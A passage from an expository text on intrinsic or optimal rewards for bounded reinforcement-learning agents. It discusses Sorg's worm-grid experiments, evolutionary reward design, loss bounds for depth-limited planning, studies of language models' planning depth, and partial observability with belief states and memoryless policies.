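Sorg accepts that rewards can encode policies and regards this as a strength. $R_\pi$ specifies only how to act, which is the opposite of what Sutton and Barto advise. A reward of 1 in a goal state and 0 everywhere else specifies only what to achieve. With that reward, almost any policy could be the best one, depending on how actions change the environment, so the agent's behavior depends heavily on its planning and learning, and on their limits. Sorg argues that a designer can choose any reward between these extremes and can leave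 more to a more capable agent.

His second reply concerns new environments. A reward influences a planning agent through its model of the environment, so when the environment and the model change, the agent's behaviour changes too. A fixed policy does not adjust this way. The disadvantage is that the agent has to plan or learn before the reward has any effect, whereas it can apply a fixed rule immediately.

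The courier example shows when this second reply works. Suppose roadworks lengthen the way round to 60 minutes. A courier with the rule "do not enter the passage" takes 60 minutes. A courier with the charge of 5 compares 11 with 60, enters the passage and takes 40 minutes on average. So the charge and the rule can lead to different choices. But when the way round takes 20 minutes, the rule does better than the charge of 5, which is too small to keep the courier out. Only the charge of 34 leads to the right choice in every case, because it matches the error in the courier's prediction. This stops being true if the passage changes and the error changes with it.

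A reward therefore carries over to new environments to the extent that it corrects a stable error in the agent. $R_\pi$ lacks this advantage because it ties the agent to $\pi$ in every environment. This weakens Sorg's two replies as a combined argument, because he uses rewards like $R_\pi$ to show that rewards can produce every policy, but his argument about new environments applies only to rewards that leave real decisions to the agent.

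Sorg's evidence for the second reply is encouraging but limited. A single reward with rounded-off numbers came close to the best available performance in two small grid worlds that confuse the same agent in different ways. He compared it with the designer's reward and with random behaviour, but not with a simple hand-written rule, which is the comparison needed to answer the triviality objection.

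According to the project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the same group later gave an agent a series of tasks, each with a different designer's reward. They showed that a function that converts the designer's reward for each task into a reward for the agent can be learned from experience, and that using it benefits the designer. A stored policy could not do this, because it does not take the designer's goal as an input. The summary gives no figures for the size of the benefit.

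### Evolution as the designer

The argument does not require the designer to be a person, and in the original 2009 version by Singh and colleagues natural selection had that part. Their 2010 paper writes the best reward for an agent $A$ as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle} \bigl[\,F(h)\,\bigr]$$

Here $F(h)$ is the fitness of a whole lifetime $h$, and $P$ gives the probability of each environment $E$ the agent might be born into. The reward $r_A$ is the same in every environment, so it can only capture what they have in common. The agent has to learn the rest during its life.

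The boxes experiment tested this division of labour. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid, which barriers divide into four rooms connected by gaps. Two of the four corners each hold a box, so there are six possible environments. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent must eat on that step before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. Each meal adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step. At all other times the agent is hungry.

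The agent used Q-learning. Its reward could depend on whether it was hungry and on the state of the two boxes, but not on where it was. In one version of the experiment it lived for 10,000 steps, with food available throughout. In the other it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half.

In both versions, the best reward produced more meals than the best reward based only on eating. When food was always available, the best reward gave the hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 for a half-open box, depending on whether the other box was closed or open. When the boxes started empty, the rewards were as follows.

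| Situation | Best reward | Best reward based only on eating |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, only one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, any other situation | −0.05 | −0.01 |

With the best reward, the agent gets a slightly higher reward for opening a box even when the box is empty. It therefore spends the first half of its life learning how to reach and open the boxes, and it is ready when the food arrives. With the reward based only on eating, every step in the first half is worth the same −0.01, so the agent has no incentive to go to the boxes.

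The best reward also made the agent run back and forth between the boxes. Waiting for an open box to close takes 10 steps on average, and walking to the other one usually takes fewer. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box. Agents given some other rewards kept both boxes open even more of the time, but they opened boxes without stopping to eat.

The winner of the search did at least as well as the reward based on eating because the search included both. The content of the winning reward is more informative than its performance. It contains no directions to the boxes, so it could not have encoded a path as $R_\pi$ does. It encourages an activity that is useful in all six environments, and Q-learning finds the route in each.

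Part of the gain, however, came from a small penalty for hunger, not from playing with boxes. Among rewards based only on eating, those with this penalty did much better than those that gave zero for hunger. The penalty leaves the goal the same and only makes untried actions look attractive.

Economists had reached a similar conclusion while studying evolution. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) asked why people care about things like food and sex instead of caring only about the number of their descendants. In their model, a person either accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Success means surviving and reproducing, and its probability is $p$ if the person accepts and $q$ if they reject. The person uses noisy signals to form an estimate $\delta$ of the difference $\Delta = p - q$. Success is worth 1 to the person and accepting is itself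 worth $y$, so the person accepts whenever $y + \delta$ is positive.

Evolution sets $y$. Provided that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average, the value of $y$ that gives the highest chance of success satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\Delta \;\big|\; \delta = -y\,\bigr] = 0$$

The person is undecided when $\delta = -y$, and at that point accepting and rejecting should actually be equally good. If the person's estimates are correct there, $y$ should be zero, and a taste for the option itself has no value. A person who fully understood the world would do best by caring only about descendants, just as an unbounded agent gains nothing from a new reward.

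The formula also gives the courier's charge. If the way round takes $L$ minutes, the courier thinks the passage saves $L - 6$ minutes, but the true saving is $L - 40$. The courier therefore overrates the passage by 34 minutes for every $L$, including $L = 40$, where the two routes are truly equal. So $y = -34$, a charge of 34 for entering.

Only the person's error when undecided matters, and it can differ from their average error. Suppose the true difference is $0.1 + 0.5\delta$ and the person's estimate $\delta$ averages 0.6. The true difference then averages 0.4, so the person overrates the option on average. The best $y$ is still $+0.2$. It pushes the agent towards accepting because the option is worth 0.1 more than the alternative when the person is undecided, at $\delta = 0$. A designer who corrected the average error would wrongly push the agent towards rejecting the option.

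Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why evolution would adjust tastes instead of improving beliefs. Trial and error can easily make a creature like carrots a little more or a little less, but it would have to search a vastly larger space to build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Their conclusion depends on this constraint, which their model represents by making the person use a single rule to interpret every signal. If evolution could fit the rule to each situation, tastes for particular actions would again be useless.

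One fixed taste cannot correct all of an agent's errors, because the errors differ between situations. In one example, a hunter judges the danger of a hunting trip well but the likelihood of a famine poorly. With a strong taste for steak, the hunter would go on trips that are too dangerous, and with a weak one, the hunter might pass up a steak that is already there. A moderate taste combined with discomfort at the sight of an uneaten steak avoids both mistakes. The discomfort applies only when the meat is in front of the hunter, which is when the hunter's judgement is least reliable.

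Sorg illustrates their argument with the fear of snakes. Many people still fear a snake after someone tells them it is harmless. This looks irrational, but people sometimes misidentify snakes, and testing a mistaken belief about one can kill them. A general fear protects them from their own errors. Samuelson and Swinkels likewise suggest that evolution is likely to make people especially afraid of dangers they cannot safely learn about from experience. The model shows that such a fear could be useful, but not that human fear of snakes arose this way.

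Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, applied the optimal reward problem to two familiar sources of discontent. People get used to improvements in their lives, and they compare what they have with what they think they should have. The simulated agents were Q-learners with the reward

$$f = w_1\, r + w_2\,\bigl(r - Q(s,a)\bigr) + w_3\,(r - \rho)$$

Here $r$ is the designer's reward. The second term compares the reward with the agent's current expectation $Q(s,a)$, so a reward the agent has come to expect counts for less. The third term compares it with a fixed aspiration level $\rho$, Simon's name for the standard an option has to meet. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration level that earned the most $r$.

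In a seven-by-seven grid where the agent could find food and then stay there, agents that used only $r$ collected about 1,322 points on average over 2,500 steps, while agents that used only the comparison term collected about 2,097. The latter did best with an aspiration level of 0.9, which meant that each empty square counted as a loss and they soon moved on to squares they had not visited.

The advantage was larger when the food moved to another corner every 1,250 steps. Over 5,000 steps, agents that used only $r$ collected about 840 points, agents that used only comparison collected about 2,669, and agents that combined comparison with expectations collected about 2,846.

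The comparison term is weaker evidence for a change of goal than these figures suggest. Apart from its weight, it is the designer's reward minus a constant, and subtracting a constant does not change which policy is best over an endless future. Sorg notes that shifting every reward by a constant $c$ has the same effect on a Q-learner as shifting its values by $c/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that kept the designer's reward and started every entry in its table at $\rho/(1-\gamma)$ would therefore explore in the same way. Dubey and colleagues' standard agents did not have these optimistic starting values. The expectation term, by contrast, changes as the agent learns, so no choice of starting values can reproduce it.

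Dubey and colleagues propose treating the agent's own reward as its happiness, though they admit this is simplistic. By this measure, the agents that collected the most food, and so served the designer best, tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 is pleased with every empty square and will probably never find the food. Too high a level also lowered the score, because the agent came to regard every square as bad. When many options were nearly alike, the same reward did not improve performance and left the agents permanently dissatisfied.

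## Loss from limited planning depth

A planner that cannot search far enough to find a reward, like the chess program that looks four moves ahead, acts at random until it happens to come within search range of one.

### How a depth-limited planner chooses

To value an action, a planner of depth $d$ works backwards from the edge of its search. Sorg and colleagues write the calculation as

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\,R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{d-1}(s',a')\,\bigr], \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

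Here $\hat T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability, according to the agent's model, that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. Because $Q_0$ is zero, the planner assigns no value to anything beyond its last step. The planner takes the action with the highest $Q_d$, breaks ties at random, and repeats the calculation from the next state.

The test used the small worm grid mentioned earlier, which has three rows of three squares. Walls separate the rows except in the left-hand column, so each row is a dead-end corridor. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. The bird can move in four directions or eat. After eating the worm, it is satiated for one step, and a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 on each step when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise. The bird always observes its position, its hunger and the worm's position.

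Suppose the bird is at the left end of the worm's corridor, two squares from the worm, and $\gamma = 0.99$. One step of planning gives the satiated state a value of 1. Two steps give eating a value of 0.99, three give the move onto the worm's square 0.980, and four give the first move to the right 0.970. A depth-4 planner therefore values going right at 0.970 and every other action at 0. A depth-3 planner on the same square observes the worm's position, but its search stops before the reward, so it values all five actions at 0 and picks one at random.

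A worm that is $m$ moves away takes a depth of $m + 2$, because the bird needs one more step to eat and another to collect the reward. After each meal the next worm is five or six moves away. Depth 8 is therefore always enough, and a bird with a depth of 6 or less begins every search at random. The grid is small enough to calculate what this costs a planner that has an accurate model and the designer's reward:

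| Planning depth | Average steps per worm | Worms per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 165 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 121 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 82 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 48 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 24 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 0.075 |
| 7 | 7.7 | 0.130 |
| 8 or more | 6.3 | 0.158 |

Sorg measured 0.0060 worms per step for a bird that moves at random, which agrees with the first row. The bird eats less than half as much at depth 6 as at depth 8.

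The discount factor also matters, although the designer counts worms per step without discounting. With $\gamma = 1$, a depth-5 planner two squares from the worm would be indifferent between setting off now and waiting a step, since both plans end in one meal, so it could keep postponing the meal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, setting off now is worth 0.970 and waiting is worth 0.961. Sorg chose 0.99 for this reason and notes that doing so slightly changes the agent's goal.

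### The worst case

A general limit on the loss follows from two facts. Let $V^*(s)$ be the optimal value of state $s$, and let $V_k(s)$ be the highest discounted reward that a plan of $k$ steps can collect from there. They differ only because of rewards that come after step $k$. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size and the model is accurate, then

$$|V^*(s) - V_k(s)| \;\le\; \gamma^k R_{\max} + \gamma^{k+1} R_{\max} + \cdots \;=\; \frac{\gamma^k R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

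Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that an agent loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ if it always takes the action that looks best according to values within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal ones. Their proof starts from the state where the agent's loss, $L$, is largest. The estimates may be $\varepsilon$ too high for what follows the chosen action and $\varepsilon$ too low for what follows the best one, so the choice loses at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$ after discounting by $\gamma$. From the next state onwards the agent loses at most $L$, which is discounted to $\gamma L$. Hence $L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L$, which rearranges to the bound.

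A depth-$d$ planner chooses its action using $V_{d-1}$ as its estimate of what follows, so $\varepsilon = \gamma^{d-1}R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting this gives

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma^d R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $d = 8$, the bound is about 18,455. The largest possible value in such a task is 100, so an agent whose rewards are never negative can lose at most 100. The bound falls below 100 only when $d$ is at least 528.

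Part of the excess is easy to remove when rewards are never negative. The planner then always gets at least as much reward as it foresees, because each time it replans, it can finish its old plan and add a step. It can therefore lose only the reward available after the first $d$ steps, which is at most $\gamma^d R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. For $d = 8$ this is 92.3 out of 100.

Some tasks come very close to that figure. Suppose an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0.001 per step, or walk for eight unrewarded steps to a place that gives a reward of 1 per step forever. A depth-8 planner finds only zero rewards along the walk, so it stays and collects a total of 0.1, while the best agent would collect 92.3. A depth-9 planner would start walking at once and lose nothing.

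*Error bounds for rolling horizon policies in discrete-time Markov control processes* (Hernandez-Lerma and Lasserre, 1990) gave conditions under which the reward of a planner that repeatedly looks a fixed number of steps ahead converges geometrically to the optimum as that number grows. But when $\gamma = 0.99$, each extra step reduces the bounds above by only 1%.

An agent can fail at its task even when its discounted loss is small. Singh and Yee point out that with heavy discounting, a policy that never reaches its goal may have almost the same value as one that does.

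The worst-case loss therefore doesn't reliably predict the loss on a particular task. At the same depth of 8 and the same discount factor, the agent tempted to stay put loses almost everything, while the bird in the worm grid loses nothing.

### Properties of a task that limit the loss

Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for features of rewards and transitions that keep the loss small when the model is accurate. (With an inaccurate model, a shorter horizon can actually improve performance.) Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of the resulting bounds. It concerns a planner that never cuts off its search but discounts more heavily, using a factor $\gamma$ smaller than the factor $\gamma_D$ by which the designer judges it. The corresponding horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$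 steps, so $\gamma = 0.875$ stands for eight. The bound is

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{\gamma_D - \gamma}{1-\gamma_D} \cdot \frac{\delta/2}{1-\gamma_D(1-\delta/2)}$$

The value variation $\kappa$ is the largest difference in optimal value between any two states under $\gamma$. If $\kappa$ is small, the state the agent ends up in hardly matters, so a mistake about the distant future causes little loss.

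The action variation $\delta$ measures how much the agent's choice of action affects the next state. For each state and pair of actions, one adds up the absolute differences between the two actions' probabilities of leading to each next state, and $\delta$ is the largest total. It ranges from 0, when actions have no influence on the next state, to 2, when two actions available in some state never lead to the same next state. When $\delta$ is 0, the agent loses nothing by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward. Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a recommender system whose current suggestions do not affect how users respond to later ones.

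With $\gamma_D = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.875$, the bound is $11.5\kappa$ when $\delta = 2$. If the actions in every state lead to the same next state 90% of the time, the bound is still about $10.6\kappa$, and at 99% it is $5.8\kappa$. The actions' influence on the next state must therefore be very weak to lower the bound much, because a small effect at each step can build up over a long future. Reducing the value variation $\kappa$ lowers the bound proportionally.

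*Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* bounds the error of planners that do cut off their search. For any fixed search depth, this bound goes to zero as the agent's control over the future decreases.

In the worm grid, the bird's moves always succeed, so $\delta = 2$, but $\kappa$ is only about 1.1 because another worm is never far off. The bound is then about 13. Unlike the bound of 18,455, this rules out some losses, since the highest possible value is about 16. But the true loss is zero, because going straight to the worm is the best policy for either discount factor.

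Lefebvre and Durand tightened the bound by measuring action variation only in states where the short-horizon and long-horizon policies disagree. The two policies never disagree in the worm grid, so the tighter bound is correctly zero there. However, calculating this bound requires already knowing the best policy.

### A bonus for actions not tried recently

Sorg and colleagues used the worm grid to test whether a different reward could make up for missing depth. They considered rewards of the form

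$$R(s,a) = \beta_E\,\phi_E(s) + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

The first feature, $\phi_E(s)$, is 1 when the bird is satiated and 0 otherwise. The second, the inverse-recency reward, depends on $c(s,a)$, the number of steps since the bird last took action $a$ in state $s$. The reward is 0 if the bird took that action there on the previous step, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. It resembles the bonus that Sutton used in 1990. Setting $\beta_E = 1$ and $\beta_c = 0$ gives the designer's reward.

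Multiplying both coefficients by the same positive number does not change which action is best, so the search covered only pairs whose squares add up to 1. For each depth from 0 to 9, the researchers looked for the pair that produced the most worms over 10,000 steps. They then compared the best pair with the designer's reward in 200 trials of 200,000 steps each. The bird learned its model from experience, but trials this long mainly measure its performance after learning.

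The gain was zero at depth 0 and at depth 8 and beyond, and it was largest in between. In Sorg's plot it stays below 0.07 worms per step at every depth. In some cases a bird with the best reward did at least as well as a bird that had the designer's reward and planned two steps deeper. In the calculated figures above, going from depth 4 to depth 6 more than triples the bird's food.

The bonus helps by replacing random wandering with a systematic search. A bird that has just eaten is at the closed end of a corridor, where four of its five actions leave it on the same square. Moving at random, it takes 15 steps on average to reach the left-hand column, which is only two steps away. With the bonus, each useless action becomes unattractive as soon as the bird has tried it. Turning back is also less attractive than going on, because it leads to squares where the bird has recently tried every action.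 The bird therefore leaves the corridor and explores the others until the worm is within planning range. It can then take the reward for eating into account and head for the worm.

This search is still imperfect because the bonus drops only after the bird actually takes an action, not while it plans. A plan to bump into the same wall four times can therefore count the same bonus four times. The balance between the coefficients also matters, because if $\beta_c$ is too large, a detour past untried actions can be worth more than the 1% that the bird loses by eating a step later.

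With five actions, there are 15,625 sequences of six steps and 390,625 of eight. For a planner that examines every sequence separately, the bonus can therefore reduce computation by a factor of 25 by saving two steps of depth. The saving is much smaller for a planner that stores one value per state, which is easy in a grid this small. The bonus also requires the bird to remember when it last took each action in each state, whereas the best policy in this fully observed grid needs no memory.

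Sorg and colleagues designed the grid to expose the limit they were studying. It suits the bonus well because the food keeps moving, so the bird always has a reason to look again. If the food stayed in one place, a bird that had found it would gain nothing from a permanent urge to try other actions. Sorg and colleagues also compared the bonus only with the designer's reward, not with other remedies for a short search, such as adding an estimate of future reward at the last state the search reaches.

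### How far ahead language models plan

A designer sets the worm-eating bird's planning depth, but researchers have to infer a language model's from its behaviour. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this with four-in-a-row, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns. They ran a tournament between 27 models and analysed the written reasoning of the 14 whose full text was available. Another model, GPT-5, converted 9,696 pieces of this reasoning into trees of the moves the models had considered.

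The deepest line in a tree averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, and individual models' averages ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research estimated that human players plan four to six moves ahead, although it inferred their depth from the moves they chose instead of reading their reasoning.

The models seemed to make little use of even the depth they had. Chen and colleagues predicted each move in two ways. One method carried values back from the ends of the tree, as a proper planner would, and the other scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The shallow method predicted better for every model they fitted. In cases where only one method was right, it was the shallow one 1,236 times and the deep one 512 times.

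They also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again. Without the paragraphs about the chosen move, the models changed their choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis too made almost no further difference. The experiment shows that the length of the move sequences a model writes out can overstate its effective planning depth. It does not prove that the deeper analysis was useless, because a shallow paragraph might still contain a conclusion that the model reached by looking deeper.

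Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how far models can plan without writing anything down. Their task resembles the bird's problem. Several branches of equal length lead from a central point, and the model has to name the first step towards a target at the end of one of them. The branches look alike at the start, so a model that cannot trace the whole path to the target has to guess.

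A small network trained from scratch learned to plan three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B managed five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could prompt with worked examples but not train, reached seven. The test was lenient, since a model passed at a given depth if it did detectably better than chance. When the researchers instead trained models to write out the intermediate steps, the models solved problems that required 20 steps, the most they tested.

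Raising a model's reasoning effort, like having it write out steps, spends more computation on a decision. In *OpenRUA* (2026), a robot-control agent based on GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 62.5% of 200 episodes at medium reasoning effort and in 69.0% of another 200 at high effort.

How much extra computation helps depends heavily on how the agent uses it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, gave five low-cost models up to four times their usual budget on 350 tasks in mathematics, programming and computer use. In one arrangement, the model produced three answers and then chose one. This raised the mathematics score of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 76.7% to 86.7%. In programming, the same arrangement lowered the five models' average by 8.6 percentage points, often because the selection step returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available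 answer in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points without extra computation.

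## Loss from crude handling of partial observability

A planner that looks far enough ahead can still do badly if it cannot tell which situation it is in. So far the bird in the worm grid has always seen where the worm is. If the bird can see the worm only when standing on it, a deeper search cannot reveal which corridor to enter. The best the bird can do is remember where it has already looked.

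### Keeping a belief state

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divide an agent for such problems into two parts. One part keeps the belief state up to date, and the other chooses an action on the basis of it. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, its old belief $b$ becomes a new belief $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s',a)\,\sum_s T(s' \mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

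The sum is the probability that the action has led to state $s'$, before the agent takes the new observation into account. $O(o \mid s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in that state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their example is a row of four squares with a goal on the third. The other three squares look identical. The agent can try to move east or west. It succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise moves the opposite way, except that it stays where it is if the end of the row blocks the move. At the start, it considers itself equally likely to be in each of the three non-goal squares. If it tries to move east and does not see the goal, its belief becomes 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After a second attempt with the same result, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent has probably passed the goal and should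 turn back, even though its latest observation is the same as the earlier ones.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict the future, so the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Keeping only the most probable state is not enough, because a badly lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess. A planner that works with beliefs needs no special rule to make this choice, because it can calculate how an observation would change its later decisions.

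Partial observability makes planning hard because an agent can hold so many different beliefs. Even four squares allow infinitely many, and a planner has to work out which ones it might reach and what to do in each. Standard methods solve a fully observed MDP in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the partially observed problem with a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and hardly anyone expects a polynomial-time method for all of those. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

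With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every partially observable problem exactly. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy scores above a given threshold, whether the reward is discounted, total or average. The longer 2003 version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, extends the result to approximate solutions, but only for undiscounted reward. With discounting, the distant future counts for so little that an algorithm can stop once it is close enough to the optimum.

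Even a nearly optimal policy is hard to find for the finite problem. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) showed that, unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a fixed percentage of the best one. These hardness results concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms are fast and close to optimal on many problems, but nobody can guarantee this in advance.

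### Acting on the latest observation

A designer can avoid beliefs by having the agent treat its latest observation as the state. The resulting policy, called memoryless, fails when two situations look alike but require different actions, because the agent has to respond to both in the same way.

When the worm is hidden, the middle square of a corridor in the worm grid is such a case. A hungry bird on that square may be on its way in to look for a worm, or on its way out after finding nothing. If its rule for the square is "go right", it returns to the end of the corridor every time it tries to leave, and if the rule is "go left", it never reaches the end. A bird that follows fixed rules like these can eat at most one worm in its life.

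Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed with an even smaller example that the loss can be as large as one likes. Their environment has two states that look the same and two actions, A and B. In the first state A earns $R$ and moves the agent to the second state, while B earns $-R$ and leaves it where it is. In the second state the roles of A and B are reversed. An agent that sees the state earns $R$ on every step, for a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that always takes the same action earns $R$ once at best and $-R$ ever after, so it loses at least

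$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \left(R - \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{2\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the best return is 10 and the best fixed action returns −8. An agent that tosses a coin on every step returns 0 on average. Randomness helps because the agent then sometimes takes the right action in each state. In a fully observed MDP, an agent would never need randomness. Strict alternation between A and B returns at least 8, because at worst the agent starts with the wrong action, loses 1, and then earns 1 on every later step. To alternate, the agent needs to remember only its last action.

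Learning does not solve the problems caused by an agent's lack of memory. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning still converges in partially observable problems if the agent explores with a fixed policy. But each value it learns is an average over the hidden states that produce the same observation, weighted by how often the agent was in each state while exploring. The values therefore depend on the exploration policy, and under any such policy they may be wrong for the agent's actual state.

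Outside such constructed cases, the loss may be small. *Learning Policies with External Memory* remarks that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, though it cites Littman's proof that finding the best one is NP-hard. In the worm grid, the best memoryless policy can be worked out exactly. Under this policy, the bird never walks into a wall, eats whenever it can, turns back at the end of a corridor, and everywhere else chooses at random among the neighbouring squares. It eats a worm every 43.7 steps on average.

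### The bird that cannot see the worm

Sorg and colleagues tested whether a different reward could help a planner with this limitation. They kept the three-corridor grid and the designer's reward from the planning-depth experiment, but the bird now observed only its position, its hunger and whether it was on the worm. Its planning depth was effectively unlimited. The bird again learned its model from counts of past outcomes, treating each observation as if it were a state. They again searched the family of rewards that combine a reward for eating with the inverse-recency reward.

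The table lists their measurements, each averaged over 200 trials of 200,000 steps, and three scores calculated from the grid's layout.

| Bird | Worms per step | Steps per worm | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with the designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 | measured |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 167 | measured |
| Best memoryless policy | 0.0229 | 43.7 | calculated |
| Planner with the best reward found | 0.0745 | 13.4 | measured |
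| Fixed tour of the three corridors | 0.1111 | 9.0 | calculated |
| Belief-state planner | 0.1153 | 8.7 | measured |
| Planner that can see the worm | 0.158 | 6.3 | calculated |

The belief-state planner scores what an agent should get by using the available information perfectly. After the bird eats, the new worm is equally likely to be at either of the other two ends. A bird that has eaten at the top or bottom should look in the middle corridor first and then go to the far one, and a bird that has eaten in the middle can start with either. This search takes 8.67 steps per worm on average, or 0.1154 worms per step.

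The planner with the designer's reward ate fewer than two worms per trial, while a bird moving at random ate about 1,200. The planner wanders at first because it has not yet found any reward. Suppose it finds its first worm the fifth time it steps onto the end of the top corridor. Its model now gives that step a one-in-five chance of revealing a worm. After the bird eats, the next worm is always in another corridor, but the model does not record whether the bird has eaten. Its estimate therefore stays at one in five for the top corridor and zero for the others, where the bird has never found a worm. The bird steps back one square and tries again. Each failure lowers the estimate, to one in six and then one in seven, but it never reaches zero, so the planner always rates another try above leaving.

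Sorg writes in his dissertation that the bird tends to get stuck exploring the same location over and over. A bird that moves at random eventually leaves the corridor, but the planner stays because it acts consistently on a false prediction, and looking further ahead only makes it more consistent. In a later version of the experiment, Sorg found that birds with the designer's reward did worse when they planned several steps ahead than when they planned only one.

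Given the best reward, the same planner with the same kind of faulty model scored about 65% as much as the belief-state planner. That reward gave eating a weight of 0.147 and inverse recency, the bonus for neglected actions, a weight of 0.989, nearly seven times as much. According to Sorg, the bonus needs so much weight because it has to both make the bird explore and outweigh the model's false predictions of nearby food.

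### How a reward can serve as memory

The bonus works because it gives the planner information about the past that its model lacks. The model predicts the next observation from the latest one alone, while the reward depends on the whole history, through a record of when the bird last took each action at each observation. When the bird has eaten at the top and stepped back to the middle of the corridor, the model cannot distinguish this from when the bird arrived a few steps earlier, but the bonus for each action is different. The bird went right from this square three steps ago, so going right again earns a bonus of 0.67. If it last went left from here 30 steps ago, going left earns 0.97, so the bird leaves.

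Because the bonuses stay fixed while the bird plans, it uses the past to decide what is worth doing now but assumes it won't need to remember anything later. The method in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (2022) makes the same compromise. It bases each decision on the full history but plans as though all later decisions will be memoryless, and its results were competitive with the best algorithms of the time.

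Memory is indispensable here, and a sceptic can object that the gain comes from memory and the change of reward is incidental. If a reward depends only on the latest observation, the bird's behaviour is memoryless once its model has settled, and no memoryless bird can eat more than 0.0229 worms per step. With the best reward, the bird ate more than three times that. Sorg's later experiment also supports the importance of memory. He tried a reward with a separate adjustable number for every pair of observation and action, which is flexible enough to produce any fixed rule from observations to actions. It did poorly, and rewards based on recency did much better.

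The bird also had to plan ahead to benefit much from its memory. In the same experiment, the recency rewards improved the score only slightly when the bird planned a single step ahead, and considerably more when it planned two or more. The record shows which places the bird has neglected, but the bird needs a plan to reach one that is several moves away. Its model is good enough for this because it predicts the bird's own movements perfectly and is wrong only about worms.

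The objection is strongest when the memory is put somewhere other than the reward. The belief-state planner has the designer's own reward and outperforms every other bird with the same observations. Even a crude memory would do. Lusena and colleagues describe policies with a small scratch memory. The agent looks up its observation and the memory's current contents in a table, which gives it an action and new contents for the memory. They mention a well-known maze for which one bit is enough. In the worm grid, a bird that visits the three corridors in a fixed order only has to remember which one comes next, so its memory needs just three possible values. It would eat 0.111 worms per step, one and a half times as many as the planner with the best reward.

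So the experiment does not show that a designer who can add memory should put it in the reward. However, the fixed tour depends on the designer knowing the layout and where worms appear, while the inverse-recency reward contains no such knowledge and could be used unchanged in a different maze. This also makes it wasteful, because it encourages any neglected action, including walking into a wall or trying to eat where there is no worm. Sorg later added a bonus for visiting places the bird had not been to recently, and he found that this encouraged useful search more directly.

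### What each kind of memory costs

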